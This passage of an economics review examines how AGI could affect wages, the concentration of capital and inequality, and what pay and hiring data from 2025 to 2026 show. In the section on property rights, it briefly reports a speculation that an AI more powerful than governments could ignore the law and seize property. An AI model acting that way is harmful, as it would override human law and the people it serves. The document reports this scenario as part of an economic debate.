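The no-AI zone would also need land, energy and materials, and would have to compete for them with an immensely productive AI economy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that this could leave people unable to live on their wages. He gives this a 1 in 3 chance of happening within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These probabilities are his guesses and are not derived from his equations.

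One way wages could fall is if AI increases the supply of labour faster than the supply of capital. Suppose output is *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *T*^*c*, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is all labour, human and artificial, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, *T* is land, and the exponents add up to 1. If *a* is 0.6 and AI increases *L* a hundredfold while capital, land and technology stay the same, wages fall by 84 per cent. Barnett admits that this is too simple, because AI would also speed up building and invention.

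Wages can fall in the slower way even if machines and buildings grow as fast as labour. If both grow *k*-fold while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of *k*^(−*c*), where *c* is land's exponent. If *c* is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages unless technology makes up the difference. Korinek roughly estimates that average pay would have to fall 20-fold to reach subsistence. That would take about a ten-trillion-fold expansion if *c* is 0.1, but only about a 20,000-fold expansion if *c* is 0.3. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how important land and energy become. The formula may understate their importance because it holds their share of income constant. If they are hard to replace, their share would grow as everything else became plentiful.

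Technology would counteract the fall in wages, perhaps for many years, but Barnett doubts that it could do so forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The cost of running an AI would eventually set the wage, and an AI might well need less energy than a person. People would still have work because of comparative advantage, but it might not pay enough to buy food.

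Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other resources are scarce, but replies that AGI would also help supply more energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and income from land combined would still rise. People who own no land might not benefit from that rise. Barnett also expects people in general to live well on investments, public benefits and charity, so the two disagree less about welfare than about wages.

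His long-run argument is sound if physical limits eventually constrain output growth. The 1 in 3 chance within 20 years is harder to defend, because wages would have to fall very far during the period when new technology would be doing most to raise them.

### Work that people want from people

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since a machine that ran faster than a sprinter would not be better to watch. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society keeps for people, such as those of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines were technically able to do all work.

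Restrepo is more sceptical. He suggests that most people would not insist on a human therapist if an AI performed as well as the best therapists in the world, had perfect knowledge of the patient, never tired and was available at any hour. In his model, the AI can make up for the missing human touch with more compute, so human therapists would be well paid, but their pay would have a ceiling.

The two views lead to very different labour shares. If people with AGI still chose to spend a tenth of their income on work by other people, the labour share could never fall below a tenth. In the economy with 1,000 units of compute, the analyst and the carer would together earn over 800 instead of 88. None of these models can predict how much people will want human service when excellent machine service costs almost nothing, because that depends on taste.

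Such work would not restore the old link between pay and scores on reasoning tests, because customers might pay for warmth, fame, beauty or shared religion. It might not spread pay widely either, since people could all watch the same few athletes. When Korinek and Suh modeled workers who differed in skill and in how easily machines could replace them, they found that an ever smaller group of superstars could earn ever more while most workers' pay fell sharply.

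### Slow robots and sudden drops

Robots may lag well behind office software. In 2024, Korinek thought robots able to do any human task were probably more than five years away, though AGI could help design them. Until they arrived, physical work would limit production, and the carer could earn far more than 80, because no amount of compute could replace her and everything else would be cheap.

In Restrepo's model, how wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do a job but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute. Pay in an occupation may dip, but it changes smoothly, and total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful but the algorithm is missing, firms adopt the algorithm as soon as someone finds it. When it covers the last task in an occupation, the ability to do that task is no longer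 scarce, and workers' pay immediately drops to *A* × CEU. Pay would therefore be highest just before it fell, making it a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to retrain.

Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two. They think the change could be slow, because many tasks would cost far more to do with AI than with people. They cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the systems' cost halved every year.

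### How quickly the ceiling could fall

The cost of AI has been falling much faster than that. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose an AI could do the whole job of an analyst paid 60,000 a year but cost 600,000 a year to run. At first, the analyst would be cheaper to employ. If the AI's cost then fell 13-fold a year, it would be about 46,000 after one year, 3,600 after two and 270 after three. After two years, the analyst could match the AI's cost only by accepting pay too low to live on. If the cost merely halved each year, it would take four years to fall below the analyst's present pay.

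Cheaper AI does not always lower wages, however. If every kind of work needed only a thirteenth as much compute, each unit of compute would produce 13 times as much. In Restrepo's formula, *A* would rise as CEU fell, and real pay would stay the same. The analyst's real pay falls when analysis gets cheaper faster than food, housing and the other things he buys. This is likely in the early years, when AI does a lot of cognitive work but little physical work such as building houses.

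The cost of a benchmark score is also a poor measure of the cost of doing a job. A benchmark consists of separate questions with known answers and supplies the information needed to answer them. An analyst has to find out what the client wants, get data from colleagues, notice when something looks wrong and take the blame for mistakes. An AI doing the same work would need much more computing per task than per test question, and the employer would also have to pay to connect it to the firm's systems and check its output. The prices of robots, electricity and insurance have not been falling 13-fold every year. If AI could do only nine tenths of the analyst's job, its price would not cap the analyst's pay, because cheap help with most of the work could make the remaining tenth more valuable.

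## Wealth in place of ability: the argument over capital, 2024 to 2026

If AI did nearly all work, a person's income would depend mostly on how much capital they owned. In December 2024 the blogger Rudolf Laine argued that money would then matter more than ever, because it could buy other people's talent, the one thing rich people now struggle to buy. Many people in the AI industry had expected money to hardly matter by that point, because everything would be cheap.

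### What money could buy

The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series that includes a revised version of Laine's argument, gives three reasons why talent is hard to buy. Someone who knows little about a field can't easily tell who is good at it. Outstanding people are rare, and even fewer have credentials that prove their ability. Many outstanding people also care more about their own projects than about money. Investors therefore pay large sums for a stake in a start-up with a handful of employees.

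AI that could do the same work would remove all three difficulties. Anyone who could pay for the computing could run copies of the best AI researcher, so nobody would need to search for another. Competition between the copies would keep them cheap. An AI mathematician would also work on dull proofs that a gifted human would refuse.

This would close the usual routes to success for able people without money. An investment fund could run hundreds of AI start-ups itself instead of backing a founder. AI would make the scientific discoveries, and original thinkers would go unnoticed among so many machine-written ideas. Laine thought politics might change least, since voters probably want human politicians. In his best case, the world would resemble a richer, more unequal and more static Norway. Everyone would live well on the income from AI, as Norwegians do on oil, but anyone important would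 owe their position to something they or their family did before AGI.

Cheap AI talent would also help a poor founder, who could hire a team she could never have afforded. But her rich competitors could hire the same AI and run more of it. Small teams now sometimes beat better-funded rivals because they have more talent, and that would happen less often if both sides had the same talent. It might still happen, because big companies also fail for other reasons, such as reluctance to undercut their own products.

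Laine did not expect governments to reduce inequality. He cited Walter Scheidel's history *The Great Leveler*, which attributes the large past declines in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Governments have also had a selfish reason to educate their citizens and keep them prosperous, because skilled workers make a country strong. That reason would weaken if AI did the work.

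By early 2026, people in Silicon Valley were talking about having only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass". Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the idea partly to Laine.

### Why Piketty's spiral failed

Laine expected the gaps between rich and poor to freeze, but the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect them to grow. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), they start from Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments. The rich would therefore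 own an ever larger share of capital until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupted the process.

Concentrated ownership of property makes incomes very unequal only if that property earns a large share of all income. Two companies produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality, because carrots are a small part of the economy. Piketty's spiral therefore also requires capital's share of income to stay high as the rich accumulate more capital.

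Whether the argument holds up depends on how fast returns fall as capital grows. Suppose capital owners have 100 between them and earn 6 per cent, for a combined income of 6. They then save until they have 200. Their combined income drops to 5 if the return falls to 2.5 per cent, but rises to 10 if the return falls only to 5 per cent.

Trammell and Patel agree with most economists that the first case fits history better. Labour and capital were complements, so extra capital was of little use without extra labour, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulated capital, they lowered its return and raised wages, so the spiral corrected itself. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this view, at least for the United States. In countries with more capital per worker, a smaller share of income also tends to go to capital.

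Piketty's main evidence for the opposite view came from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, this scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found the reverse pattern after excluding housing and adjusting for depreciation and prices.

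Full automation would make the second case more likely. Robots that could build, run and repair other robots would not need more workers as they multiplied, so each new one would still be useful. Saving by the rich would no longer push returns down enough to stop the spiral, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100 per cent. Wages might rise too, but they would become a tiny part of total income. Trammell and Patel count automation as full when capital is abundant and every human product has a machine-made alternative that customers consider fairly close, so some human jobs could remain.

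### How unequal income could become

| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest income figure on record for any country (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public shares | over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation, as a possible level | 0.95 |

If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth. In the United States, that would raise the Gini coefficient for income from 0.42 to about 0.75, the coefficient for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they would have no income unless someone gave them some. The wealth coefficient is not very reliable. Trammell and Patel first used 0.83, from a report that later disappeared from the internet.

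But people do not hold the same mix of assets, and companies would probably gain more from automation than other property. The wealthiest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of public shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Those numbers alone give a Gini coefficient of 0.90 for share ownership, and the true figure is higher because holdings also differ within each group.

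Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95, even if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate. The coefficient would be 0.95 if, for example, 5 per cent of people shared all the income equally and everyone else had none. Taxes and benefits could then make disposable income much more equal.

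Property, mostly people's own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little value, because they do not help produce chips, robots or energy, and the very rich do not want them. Most of a house's value comes from the building, which ages, or from being near other people. Scarce land seldom makes a house expensive. The price of a typical American house, about $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

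In *Taxation in a strong AI world* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen expects good homes in good places to become extremely valuable. Trammell and Patel's forecast could also be right, since they mean houses like those around Kansas City and also expect the rich to bid up the most beautiful beaches. The wealth gap between homeowners would then widen. An ordinary house would still provide shelter, even if it were worth little compared with shares.

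The biggest gains may go to companies that do not sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 per cent. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge. Large investors can send experts to inspect it, but small investors can't, so they offer less. If wealth became very concentrated, firms would have even less reason to go public, because small investors would have little money to offer them.

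Private firms also make new people rich today, because founders and early employees own part of the firm. Trammell and Patel, like Laine, expect this to stop when AI can do the founder's job.

### How saving widens the gap

Differences in saving could then widen the wealth gap between families without limit. Suppose two families each have a million dollars and earn 20 per cent a year on it. One saves half its income, so its wealth grows by 10 per cent a year. The other saves 80 per cent, so its wealth grows by 16 per cent.

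| | Saves 50% | Saves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the start | $1 million | $1 million |
| Spending in the first year | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Wealth after 50 years | $117 million | $1,671 million |
| Yearly spending after 50 years | $12 million | $67 million |

After 50 years, the second family has about 14 times as much wealth as the first. It spends less than the first for about 17 years and more after that. High returns cause most of the difference in wealth. If both families earned a 5 per cent return and saved the same fractions, the second would have only about twice as much after 50 years.

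A third family with no capital and no wages would have nothing to save, but a thrifty family with a little capital could still rise. If the second family had started with only 100,000 dollars, it would have overtaken the first after about 43 years. Laine's frozen order leaves out this kind of social mobility, which would depend on patience rather than ability.

A generous basic income would let even the third family invest. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, his reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines that everyone receives 50,000 dollars a year and that investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invested half the payment would have 25 million dollars a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the annual payment. The returns are fanciful, but the example shows how large gaps could open between people who started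 equal.

Luck and attitudes to risk would matter too. Suppose an investment either doubles or loses 60 per cent each year, with equal chances. It gains 20 per cent a year on average, but someone who invested everything would have 80 per cent of their money left after one good year and one bad one (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). Someone who invested a third of their money each year and kept the rest in cash would have about 107 per cent. A third is exactly the share given by the Kelly rule, a formula for the fastest long-run growth. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who invested roughly by this rule would eventually own almost everything. AI advisers could tell everyone the rule, but some people would be unwilling to follow it.

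### What parents would pass on

Parents now help their children through genes, upbringing, schooling and contacts as well as money, and most of these raise what a child can earn. Trammell and Patel expect that if people earned little from work, a child's eventual wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Paying for a good school would no longer make a child richer, and being clever would not make up for having poor parents.

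Today's link between ability and income would still affect who was wealthy after AGI. An engineer who bought shares with her high salary before AGI would start out wealthier than a cleaner who could not afford any. But her grandchildren would inherit the shares whether or not they were as able as she was. The link between ability and wealth would gradually weaken, while the differences in wealth remained.

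The young could also become much poorer than the old. People now build up capital from their wages and live on it in retirement. Without wages, they would have to wait for a gift or an inheritance from their parents, and medical progress might delay the inheritance for a long time. Unless their parents gave them money earlier, some people could be poor for most of their lives and very rich for the last two or three decades.

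In the past, large families often broke up fortunes. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a tycoon who has four children, each of whom has four of their own, and so on until the descendants are middle class. This happens only when wealth grows slowly. At 3 per cent a year, a fortune grows about 2.4-fold in 30 years, so each of four heirs gets about three fifths of the original fortune. At 10 per cent a year, it grows about 17-fold, so each heir gets more than four times the original fortune.

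Heirs could still spend the money, and neither they nor their children could earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to use trusts more, because trusts can pay descendants an income without letting them spend the capital quickly. Charitable foundations might also own a growing share of the world's wealth. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would still let them grow quickly if they earned 20 per cent.

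### Rich and poor countries

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Many workers in a poor country produce little because they lack modern equipment and methods. The country can raise output quickly by importing both, without inventing anything, and its low wages help attract factories.

This catch-up would slow or stop if factories did not need workers. A company could still build a robot factory in a poor country, but it would hire almost nobody, and the profits would go to its owners abroad. Local people would gain only from taxes, rent and cheaper goods. Suppose people in one country own 300,000 dollars of capital each, people in another own 20,000, and everyone earns a 20 per cent return. Their incomes are 60,000 and 4,000 dollars. If both countries save at the same rate, the first will stay 15 times as rich as the second.

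Countries with valuable natural resources might do better, as the Gulf states have by using their oil wealth to attract data centres. But natural resources bring in only about 5 per cent of the world's income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share of world income would probably stay small for a long time. And they don't own all of them. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example. If land and energy became the main limits on an automated economy, as Barnett expects in the very long run, these countries would gain more.

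Migration might also become harder. The Intelligence Curse points out that rich countries admit foreigners largely for their labor. Today a poor person can greatly increase their income by moving to a rich country, but that option could disappear at the same time as the factory jobs at home.

Growing inequality between countries seems more likely than growing inequality within them. Voters in a rich democracy can tax its capital owners, but people in poor countries cannot vote to tax capital owners in America. The change may come slowly, because poor countries will still have labour that AI companies and their customers need as long as robots remain worse than people at physical work.

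### Objections to the premises

Some critics deny that the world Trammell and Patel describe will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that their conclusion follows from their assumptions but points out that several are unstated. For the conclusion to hold, people must survive the arrival of AGI, remain the main owners of capital and keep control of their investments, and courts and governments must keep protecting property however large the fortunes become.

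**People may remain essential.** In Imas, *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to shift towards a "relational sector", where customers pay partly because a human is involved. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how this could keep the labour share high even if people cared far more about machine-made goods. Let the satisfaction people get from a quantity *K* of machine-made goods and a quantity *L* of human services be

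10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)).

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services at most 1. But one more unit of machine-made goods adds only about 10*e*^(−*K*), which shrinks quickly as they become plentiful. If prices match what one more unit adds and *L* stays at 1, the results are:

| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Price of machine-made goods | Price of human services | Labour share |
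|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. Human services take time to enjoy, and someone at a concert misses the astonishing entertainment that machines could have provided. Many people might not go even if the concert were free. Inventors, human or artificial, would also keep creating new products, so people would not tire of machine-made goods as quickly as the formula implies. New products such as cars and telephones would have proved wrong an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers.

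The American record so far supports him. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend more of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. Even so, labour's share of income fell as the country grew richer, because new technology created more uses for capital. However, that record comes from a time when machines could not replace people in most services.

**Accumulation may stop.** Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could level off at 70 or 80 per cent because AI equipment goes out of date so quickly. If equipment loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a return of 3 per cent, a new machine has to earn 33 per cent a year to be worth buying. This is a good reason to doubt that inequality would grow without limit, but it could still rise a long way, since at a capital share of 80 per cent most income would be as concentrated as the ownership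 of capital.

**Ownership may spread.** Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might help small investors by valuing private companies cheaply or pooling many people's savings. If everyone earned the same returns, one cause of the inequality spiral would disappear. But the rich would still save more, and people with no capital would still have nothing to invest.

Competition could also cut the profits of AI companies. The profits from new technologies have mostly gone to the owners of whatever people used with them. Traders who sent goods by rail, for example, gained more than the railway companies. Competition might therefore ruin some of today's AI investors while helping people who own nothing only through lower prices.

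**Property rights may not survive.** Ownership depends on someone powerful enforcing it. The blog post *on owning galaxies* compares future shareholders to the Aztecs, who had plenty of gold but could not stop the Spanish from taking it. An AI more powerful than any government could likewise ignore the law. Mowshowitz adds that even law-abiding AIs might end up with nearly everything. If they could own property, they would invest it better than people, and their share would keep growing.

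Alexander replied in the comments to *on owning galaxies* that companies are trying to build AI that follows their instructions and the law. If they succeed, he argues, today's property system could continue, because the people in charge benefit from it and nobody would have time to design another. He considers this one possibility among many.

Mowshowitz is right that anyone buying shares to secure their family's place in a world run by AI is assuming a great deal. But if property rights collapsed, people would not necessarily become more equal, because whoever had the power to take the property, whether an AI, an army or a small group of officials, could keep it.

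### Objections to the conclusion

Other critics accept that wealth might become extremely unequal but deny that this would be so bad. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had all the goods and services they wanted. Astral Codex Ten jokes that the worst case for an anxious software engineer is owning only a moon in someone else's galaxy. Mowshowitz would happily accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times his present wealth, even if other people owned galaxies.

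According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks such inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone had an income of $10 million a year. Thompson himself points out that people also tend to judge what they have against what others have, but he uses this against Trammell and Patel. He argues that if people stay envious, they will also keep wanting things made by other people, which would create work. But people would still need money to buy those things, and the work could go to a few stars.

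Some goods, such as beaches, would also stay scarce, and a family with 10 million dollars could not outbid one with 10 trillion for them. Political influence is scarce too, because one group can have more of it only if others have less. Mowshowitz considers this the best argument for worrying about inequality. A very rich person can buy newspapers and pay for election campaigns, and people whose work nobody needs could not respond by going on strike.

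Abundance would also have to reach people who own nothing. When Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued that open markets would serve people better than redistribution, Mowshowitz replied that a person with no income starves however far prices fall. In a world that rich, a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. Trammell and Patel want much heavier taxes on capital because they also want to limit the power of the rich. Alexander thinks it quite likely that voters would demand something similar once the economy no longer depended on rewarding people for hard work. Either tax would require governments that still answer to voters and can still collect taxes from the owners of the machines.

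## What pay and hiring data show so far, 2025 to 2026

If AI were having a levelling effect, the ability premium would shrink, but the labour share could stay the same. If AI were displacing people, the labour share would fall, whatever happened to pay gaps among those still in work. Falls in both measures would suggest that levelling and displacement were happening together.

Researchers seldom have ability scores, so they often use the graduate premium instead, which can mislead. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Morgan Stanley figures that put median pay at 97,000 dollars in American jobs with high exposure to AI and 46,000 dollars in jobs with low exposure. A job is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, or if people already use AI for them. Nearly 70 per cent of workers in the high-exposure jobs have a bachelor's degree, compared with about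 10 per cent in the low-exposure jobs. If AI cut pay by a tenth in every high-exposure job, the ratio of median pay between the two groups would fall from 2.1 to 1.9, and the graduate premium would fall too. That would look like levelling, even if AI had not made people's work any more equal and the savings had gone to shareholders.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The clearest change so far is in hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and divides occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three rose by about 10 per cent. Employment of young workers in the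 most exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no comparable gap among older workers, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it as an aid. Base pay hardly diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI, but the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed jobs.

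Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and complements knowledge that comes from practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on book knowledge. But this pattern was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, so they could not separate it from other problems in the graduate job market.

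Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and technology firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either could also help explain the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations on the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, which was 18 per cent for young workers. The gap did not change when they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, though their measure comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. Leaving out technology firms or computing jobs also made little difference.

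The timing also counts against a simple return to normal after the pandemic as the explanation. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. They had lost the first 13 points, and with them the gains of the boom, by November 2022, and they lost the other 17 after that.

Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the slowdown in hiring young Americans. Leigh cites research suggesting that it caused most of the slowdown, because new recruits are harder to supervise and train from a distance. In the ADP data, allowing for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 to 15 per cent, but researchers using online profiles and job advertisements found a much larger role for it. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the ADP gap more, from 18 to 9 per cent. That could mean that pandemic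 schooling left graduates less prepared, or that AI is replacing the kind of work graduates do.

The most serious doubt is whether ADP's data represent the whole country. The gap for 2022 to 2024 was 13 per cent in the ADP data but only about 2 per cent in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could have been due to chance. ADP's clients tend to be large firms, and a larger share of their workers are in exposed occupations than is the case nationally. So young people are probably finding it harder to get exposed jobs at large American employers, and AI is a plausible cause, but 19 per cent is likely too high for the whole country.

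### Little sign of an effect in Denmark and Australia

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountancy, journalism, software development and teaching. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release. Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent. The same was true for people who used chatbots every day.

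Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms buy AI and stop recruiting juniors. AI could still affect whole occupations, since a firm might stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon or because its customers now use AI themselves. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

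One Danish result is weak evidence of levelling. Chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work that requires no formal qualification. On average, those who switched went into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers'. AI may have helped them do work they could not have done before, but ambitious people may also be quicker both to try new tools and to look for better jobs. Too few people switched to raise average earnings.

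In Australia, according to Leigh, the government's employment department found that entry-level workers had mostly held their ground.

### What rests on eleven occupations

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a widely reported analysis by Edlich and Slok (2026) of the fund manager Apollo, finds that AI has already lowered pay, most of all for people who earned little to begin with. They matched official wage data for 321 occupations to an exposure score from Anthropic, which combines a list of each occupation's tasks with estimates of what AI can do and records of what people use the company's model Claude for. Edlich and Slok counted the eleven occupations that scored at least 0.5 as highly exposed. Between 2015–2022 and 2023–2025, average real pay in these occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less in total than in the rest, with no detectable change in employment.

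The estimated loss was 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 4 per cent in the third quarter. The estimates for the second and top quarters could have been due to chance. If these figures are right, AI is increasing inequality.

The eleven occupations are a weak basis for that conclusion.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Share of US workers | Change in real pay, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
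| Computer programmers | 0.75 | 0.24% | −6.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | 1.73% | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | 0.14% | +3.2% |
| Medical records specialists | 0.67 | 0.12% | +2.1% |
| Market research analysts | 0.65 | 0.33% | +2.1% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.64 | 0.03% | −1.5% |
| Non-technical sales representatives | 0.63 | 0.70% | −1.3% |
| Database architects | 0.58 | 0.08% | −2.7% |
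| Financial analysts | 0.57 | 0.25% | −0.2% |
| Software testers | 0.52 | 0.05% | −2.9% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.51 | 0.02% | −5.4% |

Real pay in these occupations fell by an average of 0.9 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while it rose by 0.4 per cent across all 321 occupations, a gap of 1.3 points. Much of the 6.7-point gap must therefore have arisen in 2025 or before ChatGPT existed. Almost half the workers in the group are customer service representatives, whose real pay rose, but the calculation gives them no more weight than statistical assistants, who are far fewer.

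The result also depends on the cut-off. Raising it to 0.6 reduces the number of occupations from eleven to seven and the estimated loss from 6.7 to 1.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. Lowering it to 0.4 takes in about 35 occupations and gives a loss of 1.9 per cent. To account for the difference between the estimates for seven and eleven occupations, the four at the bottom of the table would need to have lost about 15 per cent on average, but none lost more than 5.4 per cent between 2022 and 2024.

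The larger loss among low-paid occupations may have a cause other than AI. After the pandemic, hotels and restaurants were short of staff and raised wages. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay rose by 6.8 per cent for hotel desk clerks and 5.1 per cent for restaurant hosts. Customer service representatives gained only 2.6 per cent, so they fell behind other low-paid workers.

Exposure scores only roughly predict who uses AI. In a survey of nearly 14,000 workers that Lichtenberg describes, the scores explained about half the variation in use. Medical secretaries used AI for far less of their work than predicted, because of privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. The think tank Equitable Growth, which also drew on Anthropic's data, found that AI's overall effect on American incomes was slightly positive and depended on whether workplaces used it to help people or to automate their jobs.

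### Starting pay for juniors and seniors

A larger study from the Spanish business school IESE, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), also finds falling pay, but compares firms instead of occupations. It uses online career profiles of 138 million American workers. It measures how exposed each firm's jobs were to AI just before ChatGPT's release, then compares starting pay after the release with that at the least exposed fifth of firms. Starting pay for new positions fell by 4.5 per cent on average and by 7.7 per cent at the most exposed firms. It fell by 6.3 per cent for juniors and 5.9 per cent for mid-level workers, while pay for senior workers held steady or rose.

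Revised results in IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025, updated October 2026) put the fall in pay at about 7.5 per cent for junior positions and 3.2 per cent for mid-level ones. Official data showed that wages fell 4.9 per cent overall in sectors highly exposed to AI. Fewer people in those sectors were leaving for other employers, which could help explain how pay can fall without redundancies, because a worker with no other offer has little bargaining power.

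The profiles rarely include salaries. Azar and colleagues had 200 million observed wages from job advertisements, visa paperwork and salary websites, but a statistical model estimated the pay for many of the 450 million positions in the data. But in ADP's payroll records, which show what employers actually paid, real starting pay for young new hires had no clear relation to exposure. The official figure of 4.9 per cent is evidence that some of the fall is real, but its size for juniors is uncertain.

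Changes in who gets hired may also explain part of the fall in average starting pay. At exposed firms, the average education of people starting junior and mid-level jobs declined after ChatGPT. If less educated people now do those jobs with AI's help, average starting pay could fall even if no individual earns less than before and some earn more. That would be a form of levelling, and it would fit data from job advertisements on six continents. The consultancy PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) found that salaries grew 42 per cent faster in roles where AI takes over the routine part and leaves the expert part than in roles that AI makes easier for non-experts.

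The gap between juniors and seniors can widen without a wider gap between less able and more able people, because most seniors were once juniors, and a brilliant 23-year-old starts in the same junior job as a mediocre one. Beginners seem to be the ones losing pay or jobs, even though the experiments found that AI helps them most. Both can be true, because a tool that makes beginners much better at a task may soon do the task without them.

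### Advertised pay in Beijing

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the value of education. It analysed 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 in 1,383 neighbourhoods. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay fell by about 14 per cent for each standard deviation of a neighbourhood's 2018 exposure to generative AI. The fall was largest in 2023 and was no longer statistically significant by 2024.

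The skill premium also seemed to shrink. Exposure to AI was associated with higher pay in neighbourhoods where employers asked for little schooling and with lower pay where they asked for a lot. He et al. conclude that AI has made coding, writing and analysis less scarce, while educated people keep crowding into the same districts.

There is little evidence for that explanation, though it is reasonable. The shrinking premium comes from a simple comparison across all the years, in which one standard deviation more required schooling goes with roughly three times the advertised pay, which is hard to believe. When He and colleagues tested whether the loss after ChatGPT was larger where employers had asked for more education, they found that it was, but the difference could have been due to chance. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods had also peaked in 2021, when the Chinese government was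 tightening its regulation of technology companies. He and colleagues used each neighbourhood's mix of industries to account for the tighter regulation, the pandemic and the property slump, but this is a crude way of measuring all three.

### The graduate premium and the labour share

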